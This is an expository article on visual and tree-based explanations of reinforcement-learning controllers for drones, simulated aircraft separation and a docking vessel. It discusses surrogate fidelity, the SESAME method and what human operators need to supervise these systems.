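# Visual explanations of the rules learned by reinforcement-learning-driven unmanned systems

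## Learned controllers, rules and the people who supervise them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts the training algorithm adjusts it towards actions that earn more. Researchers use RL to build controllers for drones, vessels and other unmanned systems, and much of their work takes place in simulators and video games, where a crash does no physical damage. The trained controller is usually a neural network, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Visual explanation methods try to recover these rules from the controller and draw them as trees, graphs, diagrams or maps, so that the people who supervise the system can read them.

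### An inspection drone

A hypothetical drone photographs a power line. Every second it receives two numbers, the remaining battery charge in per cent and the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, and it takes one of three actions: continue along the line, avoid the obstacle, or return to base. The pair of numbers is the *state*, and each number in it is a *feature*. The designer sets *rewards* for different outcomes, such as +1 for each second of useful inspection, −100 for a collision and −50 for a battery that runs flat away from base. The *policy* is the learned mapping from states to actions. For example, it might map 80% charge and 40 m to the nearest obstacle to "continue".

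Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward over the whole flight:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The drone can learn to turn back because the sum includes later rewards. Returning earns nothing in the current second, but it averts a loss of 50 later. Nobody specifies the charge at which the drone should turn back. Training settles on a charge level, or a more complicated rule, because it raises the sum.

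The rule "return below 30%" is not written anywhere in the network's adjustable numbers. A small network for this drone, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,547 of them. For each state, it multiplies the inputs by some of these numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats the procedure to produce one score per action.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) present *RL-STPA*, a method for finding hazards in learned controllers. They contrast these controllers with conventional ones, which engineers build as separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control and can check one by one. They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The drone got around a tree in every run in still air, in 95% of runs with wind of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. The controller had no wind module to inspect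 beforehand, so the team found the weakness by adding wind and counting failures. In some of the successful runs in still air, the drone passed closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 m.

### Environment rules and strategies

The word "rule" has two meanings here. An *environment rule* is a statement of what an action or condition leads to in the world, such as "a minute of flight uses 2% of the battery." A *strategy* is a recurring pattern in what the agent does across many states, such as turning back when the battery is at around 30%. If a differently trained controller flies the same drone, the environment rule still holds, but the strategy may disappear.

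A headwind has the opposite effect. The battery drains twice as fast, and the drone still turns back at 30% charge but no longer reaches the base. A supervisor who knew only the strategy would predict the turn but not the forced landing.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly divides methods for explaining policies into those that make the policy itself readable and those that make its environment readable, including the states, the rewards and the way one state leads to the next.

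### The same drone drawn three ways

The top node of a decision tree for the drone tests whether the charge is below 30%. If it is, the branch ends in "return". If not, the next node tests whether the nearest obstacle is closer than 5 m, and its branches end in "avoid" if it is and "continue" if it isn't. The tree shows what the drone will do in a given state and which threshold determines that action, but not what happens afterwards.

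A *policy graph* also shows what follows each action, and so how a flight under the policy tends to unfold. Its nodes are groups of similar states, here "path clear", "obstacle near", "battery low" and "at base". Its arrows are actions, labelled with the probability of reaching each next node, which an analyst can estimate by counting transitions in recorded flights. For example, the action "continue" from "path clear" might lead back to "path clear" with probability 0.90, to "obstacle near" with 0.08 and to "battery low" with 0.02. These probabilities depend on both the controller's strategy and the environment, so a new controller or a windier site would change them.

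In a *causal graph*, the nodes are variables and the arrows show which variables influence which others. For a drone, wind and the chosen action both affect battery charge, which affects whether the drone gets home. The chosen action also affects obstacle distance, which affects whether the drone collides with something. The graph shows why an action matters and what would change if the wind picked up, but it does not, on its own, show which action the drone will take.

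Policy graphs and causal graphs look alike and are easy to confuse. Suppose the only trees stand at the far end of the power line. In the recorded flights, "battery low" will then often follow "obstacle near", and the policy graph will have a strong arrow between them, even though the trees don't drain the battery. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, warned that causal wording misleads when the technique behind it detects only correlations.

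### Surrogate models and fidelity

The network flies the drone, and the small tree above is a *surrogate model*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network's policy and is used to explain it. The usual way to get one is *distillation*, which means letting the network act, recording the states and its actions, and training the tree to reproduce the actions from the states.

If the tree is allowed to steer, its small errors lead it into states that the network seldom visited, so the recordings contain little data on them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the imitation algorithm DAgger, which repeatedly adds states reached by the tree to those reached by the original policy and retrains the tree on the enlarged collection.

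How good is the imitation? *Fidelity* is the share of states in which surrogate and policy choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{tree}}(s) = \pi_{\text{network}}(s)\}$$

$S$ is the set of test states, $|S|$ is the number of states in it, and the term in the sum is 1 where the two actions match and 0 where they differ. Ten invented states for the inspection drone show how the formula works.

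| State | Charge | Obstacle | Network | Tree | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40 m | continue | continue | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 m | continue | continue | 1 |
| 3 | 70% | 3 m | avoid | avoid | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 25 m | continue | continue | 1 |
| 5 | 55% | 4 m | avoid | avoid | 1 |
| 6 | 45% | 30 m | continue | continue | 1 |
| 7 | 35% | 4 m | return | avoid | 0 |
| 8 | 28% | 20 m | return | return | 1 |
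| 9 | 20% | 2 m | avoid | return | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 15 m | return | return | 1 |

The tree and the network match in eight of the ten states, so fidelity is 80%. The worrying mismatch is in state 9, where the tree has the drone head home with a branch two metres away, while the network gets clear of the branch first. An operator who relied on the tree could mistake this sound manoeuvre for a malfunction. Adding ninety states of easy cruising, in which the tree and network always match, would raise fidelity to 98% without correcting the tree's error in state 9.

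It therefore matters where the mismatches occur. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) examines this for simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets. Each drone's tree was trained on 100,000 recorded state-action pairs and tested on 20,000 others. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Of the disagreements, 68% arose in crowded areas, with three or more neighbours in communication range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. In line with this, the collision figures were close. Analysis of the trees gave a 0.3% chance of a collision during a mission, against 0.2% for the networks in simulation. The gap was larger for the chance of capturing all three targets, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the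 networks.

Each tree needs about 1,800 internal nodes to reach that fidelity, which is too many for a supervisor to read. Limiting the trees to ten levels instead of fifteen lowers fidelity to 91.2%, and a ten-level tree can still hold up to 1,023 tests. Farooq and Iqbal intend the full tree for a verification program and propose that human auditors extract branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These branches are readable but cover only a small part of the policy.

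A larger distilled model is not always more faithful to the original policy. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves matched the original policy's action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total did so in 63.3%.

Fidelity also does not measure skill. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) distilled policies for two Atari video games. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man matched the original policy in 82.9% of states and still played poorly. A decision tree for Road Runner matched in 54.7% of states, yet scored better than the policy it imitated. That tree is a better controller but a bad explanation, because it mispredicts the original agent's action in nearly half of states.

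### Local, global and other kinds of explanation

A *global explanation* describes the whole policy, as the full tree does. A *local explanation* covers one decision, such as why the drone just turned back at 35% charge. It can be a single path through the tree or a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each feature contributed to that decision. Local explanations are short, but even a large collection of them does not describe the whole policy.

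*xSRL* (2024) combines the two kinds in one graph, adding risk estimates for particular states to a summary of the policy. Under deliberate attacks on the agent, however, the fidelity of its actions fell to 42.8%, so a fidelity figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Farooq and Iqbal later noted a similar limit on their own drone results, which hold for the random starting positions used in training but might not hold for clustered or hostile ones.

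Few works in this field use graphs. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, selected through 2024, and sorted them by what they explain. He counted 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions, with some works in more than one category. The policy explanations include 34 surrogate models, of which half are decision trees and nine are graphs. Another 54 works instead train a policy that is itself readable, such as a tree or a set of if-then rules. This removes the fidelity problem because the readable object is the controller.

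The rest of the field uses quite different methods. Some select video-like clips of important moments. For agents that take images as input, heat maps mark the pixels that most affected an action. Five works use causal models to explain an action by its effects, and Saulières classifies these as explanations of single actions rather than of the policy.

Few of these methods have been tested with users. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable RL, 55 (23%) include a user study. The 2022 survey found 12 of 49 (24%). The two surveys chose their papers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that user studies are becoming more common. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a preference for measuring fidelity and performance over testing with people. It argues for measuring *actionability*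 as well, meaning whether an explanation changes what people do.

### What an operator needs

The *operator* is the person who supervises an unmanned system and can intervene. Operators are often experts in the task but not in machine learning. Developers want explanations for debugging, whereas an operator supervising a flight needs to predict what the system will do next, notice when it errs and decide whether to step in.

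For the inspection drone, prediction means knowing that at 32% charge it will soon turn for home. Noticing an error is harder. If the drone carries on at 15%, the operator can see from a faithful tree that this departs from its usual strategy. But if the drone has learned to carry on at 15%, a faithful tree will show that too, and the operator has to recognise the mistake from knowledge of batteries and wind. Fidelity measures only how closely the tree matches the policy, whether or not the policy is good. Whether to intervene depends on what will happen if nobody does, and how soon, which depends on the environment's rules at least as much as on the drone's strategy.

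Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, list problems that arise when people work alongside automation, including loss of situational awareness, excessive trust and surprise at what the machine does. They call for interfaces that let people interpret a system's decisions and recognise its limits. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers cyberattacks on drones, not RL, notes that drone operators need information on anything from flight control to network security, and that no single form of explanation suits them all.

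*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a set of 17 questions about the safety of RL in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. The questions are grouped under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. They work as a demanding checklist, since every answer needs supporting evidence. Under human control, one question covers taking over from the agent, three cover oversight during operation and one covers analysis after a failure.

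Question 16 is whether the system highlights, for the human overseer, the factors and states that most affect behaviour and safety. Two co-authors answered it for their own work on small drones. For a system that keeps drones away from obstacles and each other, the planned screen would show each drone's proposed path, the minimum separation distances, a record of events and errors, and a warning when the agent is stuck and needs to switch to a fail-safe. For a system that plans battery-efficient routes, the overseer would see candidate paths with the agent's confidence and the risk of something intruding on them. An outside expert, answering for small ground vehicles, marked the question as not applicable because only the people who train those vehicles supervise them in operation.

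Both drone answers describe intended designs, and Dearstyne and colleagues report no trial with operators. The proposed paths would help an overseer predict where a drone will go, and the error record and stuck warning would help them notice trouble. Neither list includes the strategy behind a path, so an overseer could see where a drone was about to go without learning what would have made it go somewhere else.

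## Aircraft separation: a decision tree drawn for pilots and controllers

*Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning* (Guo, Zhou and Wei, 2022) presents SESAME, a method for explaining a learned policy that keeps simulated aircraft apart. SESAME is meant to show which part of the surrounding traffic led to a decision. It draws one set of pictures for pilots and air traffic controllers to use as the traffic moves, and another for certification agencies to study afterwards.

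### A speed decision every 12 seconds

All the traffic is simulated in BlueSky. Aircraft enter a sector at random moments and follow set routes that cross at several intersections. Every 12 seconds, the interval at which en-route radar updates positions, each aircraft accelerates, decelerates or holds its speed. Aircraft cannot turn to avoid each other. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), from the same research group, simplified the traffic further by making every aircraft an Airbus A320.

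All the aircraft use the same policy. The aircraft making the decision is the *ownship*, and the others it must take into account are *intruders*. The policy receives the ownship's speed, acceleration, route and distance to its destination at the edge of the sector. For each intruder, it receives the same four features, plus the distance between the two aircraft and the distance from each to the intersection. With five intruders, the policy receives about 40 features.

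Guo and colleagues explained two neural networks from their group's earlier work, D2MAV-A and D2MAV-NC, in two simulated sectors, case A and case B. The reward penalises aircraft for every change of speed and for getting too close to each other, most heavily when they are less than 3 distance units apart. It includes no bonus for reaching the destination.

### How a soft decision tree reaches an action

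The small tree for the inspection drone compared one feature with one threshold at each node and followed one branch. A *soft decision tree* weighs all the features at every node and gives each branch a probability. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used such trees as readable stand-ins for networks that classify images. On handwritten digits, the network reached 99.21% accuracy, a tree trained with the help of the network's outputs reached 96.76%, and a tree trained on the correct answers alone reached 94.45%.

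Guo and colleagues distilled SESAME's trees from the two policies. At node $k$, the probability of taking the left branch is

$$p_k(s) = \sigma(\beta \, s \cdot w_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s$ is the list of feature values and $w_k$ is the node's list of weights. The product $s \cdot w_k$ multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ pushes that number closer to 0 or 1, so the node behaves more like a yes-or-no test.

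In the better version of the tree, each feature is first normalised by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 0 then means "average", and −1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations below average.

An invented tree of depth two, with three features and $\beta = 2$, shows the calculation. At the root:

| Feature | Normalised value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to destination | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
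| Distance to closest intruder | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.90 |
| Own speed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 1.09, so the probability of going left is σ(2.18), or 0.898. The left-hand node has its own weights for the same features, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.4. Its sum is −1.39, which gives a probability of 0.058 for left and 0.942 for right. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it:

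$$P(\text{left, then right}) = 0.898 \times 0.942 \approx 0.846$$

If the right-hand node's weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the other three paths have probabilities of about 0.05 each.

Each path ends in a leaf, which stores one number $\phi_c$ for each action $c$. The leaf converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$Q_c = \frac{e^{\phi_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\phi_{c'}}}$$

If the most probable leaf stores 2 for decelerate, 1 for hold and 0 for accelerate, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the tree's output is "decelerate". The leaf gives the same probabilities to every state that reaches it, so traffic affects the output only through the branching.

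The other three leaves also had some probability, and a tree can average over all the leaves. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, but the explanation then has to include every node in the tree. They therefore used only the most probable leaf, so the explanation is the list of nodes on the path to it.

### The tree plot and the trajectory plot

SESAME's *tree plot* shows the weights at every node as a heatmap. Each row is an aircraft and each column a feature, and a larger, darker square means a larger weight. Red marks positive weights and blue negative ones. Under the branching formula, a red square means that a higher value pushes the decision towards the left branch, not that the aircraft should accelerate. Orange arrows trace the path to the chosen leaf. A tree of depth three has seven nodes and nearly 300 squares, which is a lot to read in the 12 seconds before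 the next decision.

The *trajectory plot* is much simpler. For each node on the path, it shows only the feature with the largest weight, positive or negative, on a map of the routes and aircraft. A tree of depth three therefore yields three highlighted features. Distances appear as lines, and text boxes give the advised action and the explanation.

In the paper's worked example, from case A, an aircraft near an intersection decelerates. The tree imitates D2MAV-NC and has a depth of three. Its root node gives the most weight to the ownship's distance to its destination, the second node to the third intruder's distance to its destination, and the last node to the distance between the ownship and the closest intruder. The map highlights these three distances.

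Guo and colleagues interpret the manoeuvre as avoiding a possible collision at the intersection. That is plausible, but none of the highlighted distances is to the intersection, although the policy also receives distances to it. So the operator has to work out the intersection's role from the map.

They also find it sensible that the tree's root emphasizes the destination, since the aircraft's ultimate goal is to get there, but the reward doesn't include that goal. On a fixed route, distance to the destination gives the aircraft's position, so the tree may be using it to determine which intersections lie ahead. If so, an operator who thought the emphasis reflected a goal of reaching the destination would misunderstand it.

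### How often the tree and the policy agree

Guo and colleagues measured the trees' fidelity on recordings from 100 simulated episodes. They compared the soft trees with ordinary "hard" trees and with random choice, which scores 33.33%. The soft trees below include the normalisation step.

| Case | Policy | Tree | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
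| A | D2MAV-A | soft | 68.49% | 76.34% | 78.55% | 78.35% | 76.71% | 78.17% |
| A | D2MAV-A | hard | 69.34% | 67.67% | 74.33% | 75.53% | 73.05% | 76.42% |
| A | D2MAV-NC | soft | 46.61% | 87.76% | 90.75% | 94.15% | 95.10% | 95.80% |
| A | D2MAV-NC | hard | 42.87% | 72.64% | 76.58% | 82.55% | 85.81% | 85.83% |
| B | D2MAV-A | soft | 57.50% | 71.64% | 78.96% | 82.63% | 84.66% | 88.18% |
| B | D2MAV-A | hard | 44.69% | 48.43% | 59.30% | 68.63% | 71.15% | 71.30% |
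| B | D2MAV-NC | soft | 88.93% | 91.72% | 94.72% | 96.07% | 97.26% | 97.67% |
| B | D2MAV-NC | hard | 71.44% | 88.96% | 88.96% | 90.70% | 90.50% | 91.66% |

At depth three in case A, the soft tree matches D2MAV-NC in 90.75% of states but D2MAV-A in only 78.55%. A deeper tree doesn't match D2MAV-A any better in case A, although it does in case B. Guo and colleagues suggest that deeper trees have too many weights for training to set them all well.

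The hard trees compare better with the soft trees than the table suggests, because a soft node with 40 weights is far more complicated than a hard node with one threshold. For D2MAV-A in case A, a hard tree of depth six reaches 76.42%, only about two points below the best soft tree, and explains each decision with at most six simple comparisons. For D2MAV-NC in the same sector, the soft trees have a clearer advantage.

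Random choice is too weak a baseline. A soft tree of depth one has two leaves, so it can select at most two of the three actions, yet it matches D2MAV-NC in 88.93% of states in case B. The policy must therefore choose one of two actions at least that often. A baseline that always selects the policy's most common action would have been more informative.

At a match rate of 78.55%, the explanation belongs to the wrong action in slightly more than one decision in five. An aircraft makes five decisions a minute, so a mismatch occurs about every 56 seconds on average. One snapshot of case B contains 27 aircraft. At that sector's match rate of 78.96%, a controller who displayed explanations for all of them would see about 28 mismatches a minute.

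In a mismatch, the aircraft might accelerate while the tree's path ends at "hold", and the highlighted distances would then explain an action the aircraft isn't taking. Software could compare the two actions and withhold the explanation when they differ, but Guo and colleagues describe no such check. They also don't break the scores down by action or by distance between aircraft, so it is unclear whether mismatches are more common near busy intersections.

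### Is the largest weight the reason?

Even when the actions match, the trajectory plot can highlight the wrong factor. In the invented root node above, distance to destination has the largest weight, 0.9, so the plot would highlight it. But its value is close to average, so it adds only 0.09 to the sum, while the intruder's distance adds 0.90.

Changing one feature at a time confirms this. Setting the distance to the destination to its average lowers the probability of going left from 0.898 to 0.881, while setting the intruder's distance to its average instead lowers it to 0.594. The tree goes left because of the intruder's distance, and the plot would not show this.

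Normalisation makes the weights of speeds and distances comparable, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a weight shows how much a feature could matter, not how much it matters now. Ranking features by weight times current value, as in the table's last column, would be better, and the tree already computes those products.

Under this rule, each node also highlights the same feature every time, because its weights don't change after training. The root's feature therefore appears in every explanation, whatever the traffic. A depth-three tree has four routes through its nodes, so the plot can show only four combinations of highlights.

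Experiments on other soft trees suggest that the discarded weights matter. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained soft trees as policies, then converted them to ordinary trees by keeping only the largest weight at each node. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much an improved version of this conversion lowered scores. The average score dropped from 500 to 128 on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, and from −310 to −1,343 on a pendulum task. The conversion also replaces the probabilities with yes-or-no choices, so the discarded weights may not account for the whole drop.

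At the root of one of their soft trees for CartPole, the cart's position has a weight of −1.14 and the pole's angle a weight of 0.94. The weights are close in magnitude, but the largest-weight rule would select only the position and leave out the angle, even though the task is to keep the pole upright.

For certification agencies, SESAME uses a feature attribution method that works directly on the network instead of the surrogate. The method randomly shifts the aircraft's positions and speeds 1,000 times, records how the probability of each action changes, and fits a straight-line approximation to those changes. A heatmap shows how strongly each aircraft's position and speed affect each action.

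Guo and colleagues used these heatmaps to look for strategies in D2MAV-A. When an aircraft flies between two others on the same route, a smaller gap behind makes it more likely to accelerate, and a smaller gap ahead makes it more likely to slow down. When two aircraft approach an intersection, the nearer one tends to accelerate while the other holds its speed or slows down. Three of the four pairs they examined behaved this way. In the fourth, both accelerated, apparently because the farther aircraft also had to stay ahead of other traffic.

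An operator could use rules like these to predict what the aircraft will do, but couldn't do so from the three highlighted distances. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a handful of aircraft in a single snapshot. The worked examples for the tree and the heatmaps also use different policies and sectors, so they don't show whether the two methods would identify the same factors for the same decision.

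### What controllers have judged

Guo and colleagues tested SESAME only in simulation, without pilots or controllers, and judged for themselves whether its explanations were reasonable. *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, a George Washington University dissertation posted in 2023 that includes SESAME, concludes that the method can help improve users' trust, but bases this on numerical experiments rather than tests with users.

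Later work on RL for air traffic has not filled the gap. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a policy to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, and drew bar charts showing which features its decisions were most sensitive to. They report no trial with controllers either. When the aircraft is near the zone, the tallest bars are those for the coordinates of the zone's centre. But the zone never moves in their simulation, so these bars show how the policy would respond to a change that never occurred in training.

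Controllers did judge a similar display for agents that don't use RL. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. When an aircraft was selected, the screen highlighted the other aircraft that constrained it, much as a trajectory plot does. For Falcon, the screen also showed the plans.

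The highlights helped the controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead, and the controllers objected that a catch-up speed of 12 knots was "basically nothing". They found Falcon's complete plans useful but hard to take in. Seeing how an agent worked did not always make the controllers trust it, because they often thought its decisions fell short of good professional practice.

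These preliminary findings suggest that controllers might read a trajectory plot by checking whether the highlighted aircraft is the one that matters. If it isn't, they would probably blame the policy, although with SESAME the error might come from the surrogate or the largest-weight rule.

### Controllers built from readable rules

A surrogate is unnecessary if the controller is itself a tree. Marton and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees directly as policies, averaging about 50 nodes each. These trees matched a neural network's score of 500 on CartPole, but scored −57 on a simulated landing task where the network scored 241. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), on bridge maintenance, instead trains a soft tree as the policy and then converts it into a tree with yes-or-no branches, whose nodes can still combine several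 features.

Another way is to use *fuzzy logic*, whose rules contain words such as "high" and "low" that can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose one rule for a drone in a swarm is to postpone a task if the risk is high and the task's priority is low. If "risk is high" is true to degree 0.8 and "priority is low" to degree 0.7, the rule applies with strength 0.7, because "and" is commonly taken to mean the smaller of the two degrees. If a rule in favour of continuing applies with strength 0.3, the combined recommendation is to postpone. RL can then adjust the numbers behind the words, such as the point at which a risk starts to count as high.

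Ernest, Arnett and Phillips built a controller of this kind at the company Thales for small battles in the video game StarCraft II (*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, 2023). An evolutionary algorithm tuned its 150 rules over 9,000 simulated engagements, keeping and recombining the versions that scored best. The controller's explanation for a soldier's choice of target can be, for example, that the target's health is very low and nobody else is attacking it. These are the terms of the rule that contributed most to the choice, so the explanation comes from the controller's own calculation.

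Because the rules were readable, the team could also repair them. The team wrote four safety requirements and used a program to check them for every possible input. The trained controller violated three. One of the three required that a healthy soldier who is not under attack get a very low priority for healing. The team traced the violation to a single rule and changed its output from "low" to "very low". Another requirement forbade the tank from hitting its own side. After the repair, the controller met this requirement but lost the test battle as a result. Ernest and colleagues report no study of whether other people understood the explanations.

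The researchers kept the controller small by using their knowledge of the game to divide the controller's ten inputs among blocks of two. A single block with all ten inputs, at five levels per input, would have needed about 39 million rules. A reduced version with 4.2 million rules fitted into the computer's memory but learned much less well. The aircraft policies have roughly 40 inputs, for which a single block would need more than 10²⁷ rules, so someone would first have to decide which inputs to group together.

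For drones, the combination of fuzzy rules and RL is less advanced. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) uses fuzzy rules to work out how far a drone should turn to follow a target in its camera image, but the rules were fitted to data without RL. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes an RL-tuned system at the German Aerospace Center to help operators plan drone-swarm missions. Experts would write the rules, and RL would adjust the rules' weights and the meaning of their terms within fixed limits. When a drone failed or conditions changed, the system would recommend a new plan and explain it in a sentence.

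The system is still a design. Özcan and colleagues plan to test it in simulated disaster missions with operators of varying experience, and expect better awareness of the situation, more trust and better decisions. They also acknowledge that RL could make the system less intuitive, even if it never changes the form of a rule. Training might, for example, lower the charge at which a battery counts as "sufficient" from 60% to 35%. The rule on the operator's screen would read the same, but drones could set out with much less charge.

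## A docking vessel explained to developers and to seafarers

The simulated aircraft had three possible actions, but a docking vessel's controller sets the force and angle of several thrusters at once, each anywhere within a range. A tree with one fixed action per leaf would imitate it badly. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) instead put a formula in each leaf. They used the tree to explain a vessel docking in a simulation of Trondheim harbour in Norway, and designed one display for the controller's developers and another for the seafarers who would supervise it.

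### Nine features and five controls

The policy is a neural network from a 2020 master's thesis by Ella-Lovise Rørvik. It brings the vessel from up to 400 m away to a *berthing point* beside the quay and holds it there, but does not tie it up.

The state has nine features. Two give the distance to the berthing point, one measured ahead of the vessel and one to its side. A third is the difference between the vessel's heading and the heading it should have at the quay. Three more are its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Another two give the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and a yes-or-no feature records whether the vessel has hit anything.

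The policy has five outputs. Four set the force (−70 to 100 kilonewtons, kN) and angle (−90 to 90 degrees) of each of the two swivelling thrusters at the stern. The fifth sets the force of a fixed thruster in the bow, which pushes sideways with up to 50 kN in either direction.

The vessel earns reward for getting close to the berthing point and then facing the right way, and loses reward for going near obstacles or touching them. At first the penalty discouraged docking, because the quay is also an obstacle, so Rørvik added a reward for shortening the distance to the berth. Training took about 6 million steps. The network has two hidden layers of 400 units each and about 166,000 adjustable numbers.

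The simulation is stricter than a real harbour in forbidding even a gentle bump against the quay, but laxer in other ways. The training left out harbour speed limits and the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so no explanation of this policy can show how it applies them.

### A tree with a formula in every leaf

In a *linear model tree*, each branching node compares one feature with one threshold, as in the inspection drone's tree. Each leaf then calculates its output from the features:

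$$y = \sum_f w_f x_f + C$$

Here $x_f$ is the value of feature $f$, $w_f$ is its weight in that leaf, and $C$ is a constant. Every leaf of the docking tree has five such formulas, one per control. SESAME's soft trees instead have weights at the branching nodes and fixed numbers in the leaves.

The program that builds the tree starts with all the recorded states in one leaf. For each feature, it tries a series of evenly spaced thresholds, shifted slightly at random. Each threshold divides the states into two groups. The program fits formulas to each group and measures how far their outputs are from the policy's. It keeps the best split and repeats the search in the new leaves. It stops when the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves, or when no split both reduces the error and leaves enough states on each side.

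Limiting the number of leaves rather than the depth lets the tree grow deep near the quay, where manoeuvres are intricate, and stay shallow in open water. The method is *greedy*, meaning it chooses the best split available at each step and never revises it, so it misses any good split that becomes available only after a poor one.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) describe an earlier version of the tree, which had 681 leaves. They had presented it at a conference in 2021. To collect enough data on difficult parts of the harbour, they let each tree steer the vessel, took more samples from the runs that failed and built a new tree. They did this ten times and kept the ninth tree.

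The later work replaced this slow procedure with a fixed order of features. The program first looks for splits on the distance to the berth and the heading, then on the obstacle, and then on the speeds. It leaves out the collision feature, which matters only in training. Gjærum and colleagues chose the order to resemble the logic of a ship's guidance system and did not systematically compare it with other orders.

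With fewer splits to try, the program built a ten-leaf tree in 52.7 seconds instead of 74.8, and a 50-leaf tree in 117.9 instead of 171.5. The trees also became smaller and more accurate. The table gives the average error for each control, with the two stern thrusters listed separately.

| Tree | Depth of leaves | Stern forces | Stern angles | Bow force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 681 leaves, earlier work | 5–15 | 15.84 and 14.23 kN | 16.61° and 13.75° | 9.08 kN |
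| 467 leaves, no fixed order | 3–16 | 11.85 and 9.04 kN | 7.90° and 14.09° | 3.84 kN |
| 312 leaves, fixed order | 3–12 | 3.55 and 3.33 kN | 2.46° and 3.66° | 1.30 kN |
| 100 leaves, fixed order | 3–11 | 4.57 and 4.02 kN | 3.43° and 4.81° | 1.77 kN |

The test of the 681-leaf tree was harder because each run was cut at 800 steps to leave out the easy period after docking. It is fairer to compare the 312-leaf tree with the 467-leaf tree, and the 312-leaf tree has less than half the error of the 467-leaf tree on every control.

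None of these trees is readable as a whole. Each formula has eight weights and a constant, so the 312-leaf tree contains 14,040 numbers besides its thresholds, and the 100-leaf tree contains 4,500. Gjærum and colleagues argue that the choice between them should therefore depend on accuracy, and they use the larger one. They measured how long it took to build trees with 10 and 50 leaves but do not report how accurate those trees were, so it is unclear how much fidelity a readable tree would lose.

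### How well the tree imitates the policy

The share of matching actions is useless as a measure of fidelity here because two continuous outputs almost never match exactly. Gjærum and colleagues instead looked at the errors in the controls, the total forces on the vessel, the paths it takes when the tree steers it, and the rewards.

The 312-leaf tree's average error for each control is between 1.3% and 2.1% of that control's range, but the errors vary a lot. For one stern thruster, the average error is 3.55 kN and the standard deviation is 7.78 kN, which suggests many small errors and a few large ones.

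The error in a single control can also be misleading. If a stern thruster is producing no force, the tree could get its angle wrong by 60 degrees without affecting the vessel, while small errors in several thrusters can add up. The team therefore calculated the total force and turning effect on the vessel in two runs. The tree's curves are very similar to the policy's, but they sometimes jump when the vessel's state moves from one leaf to another.

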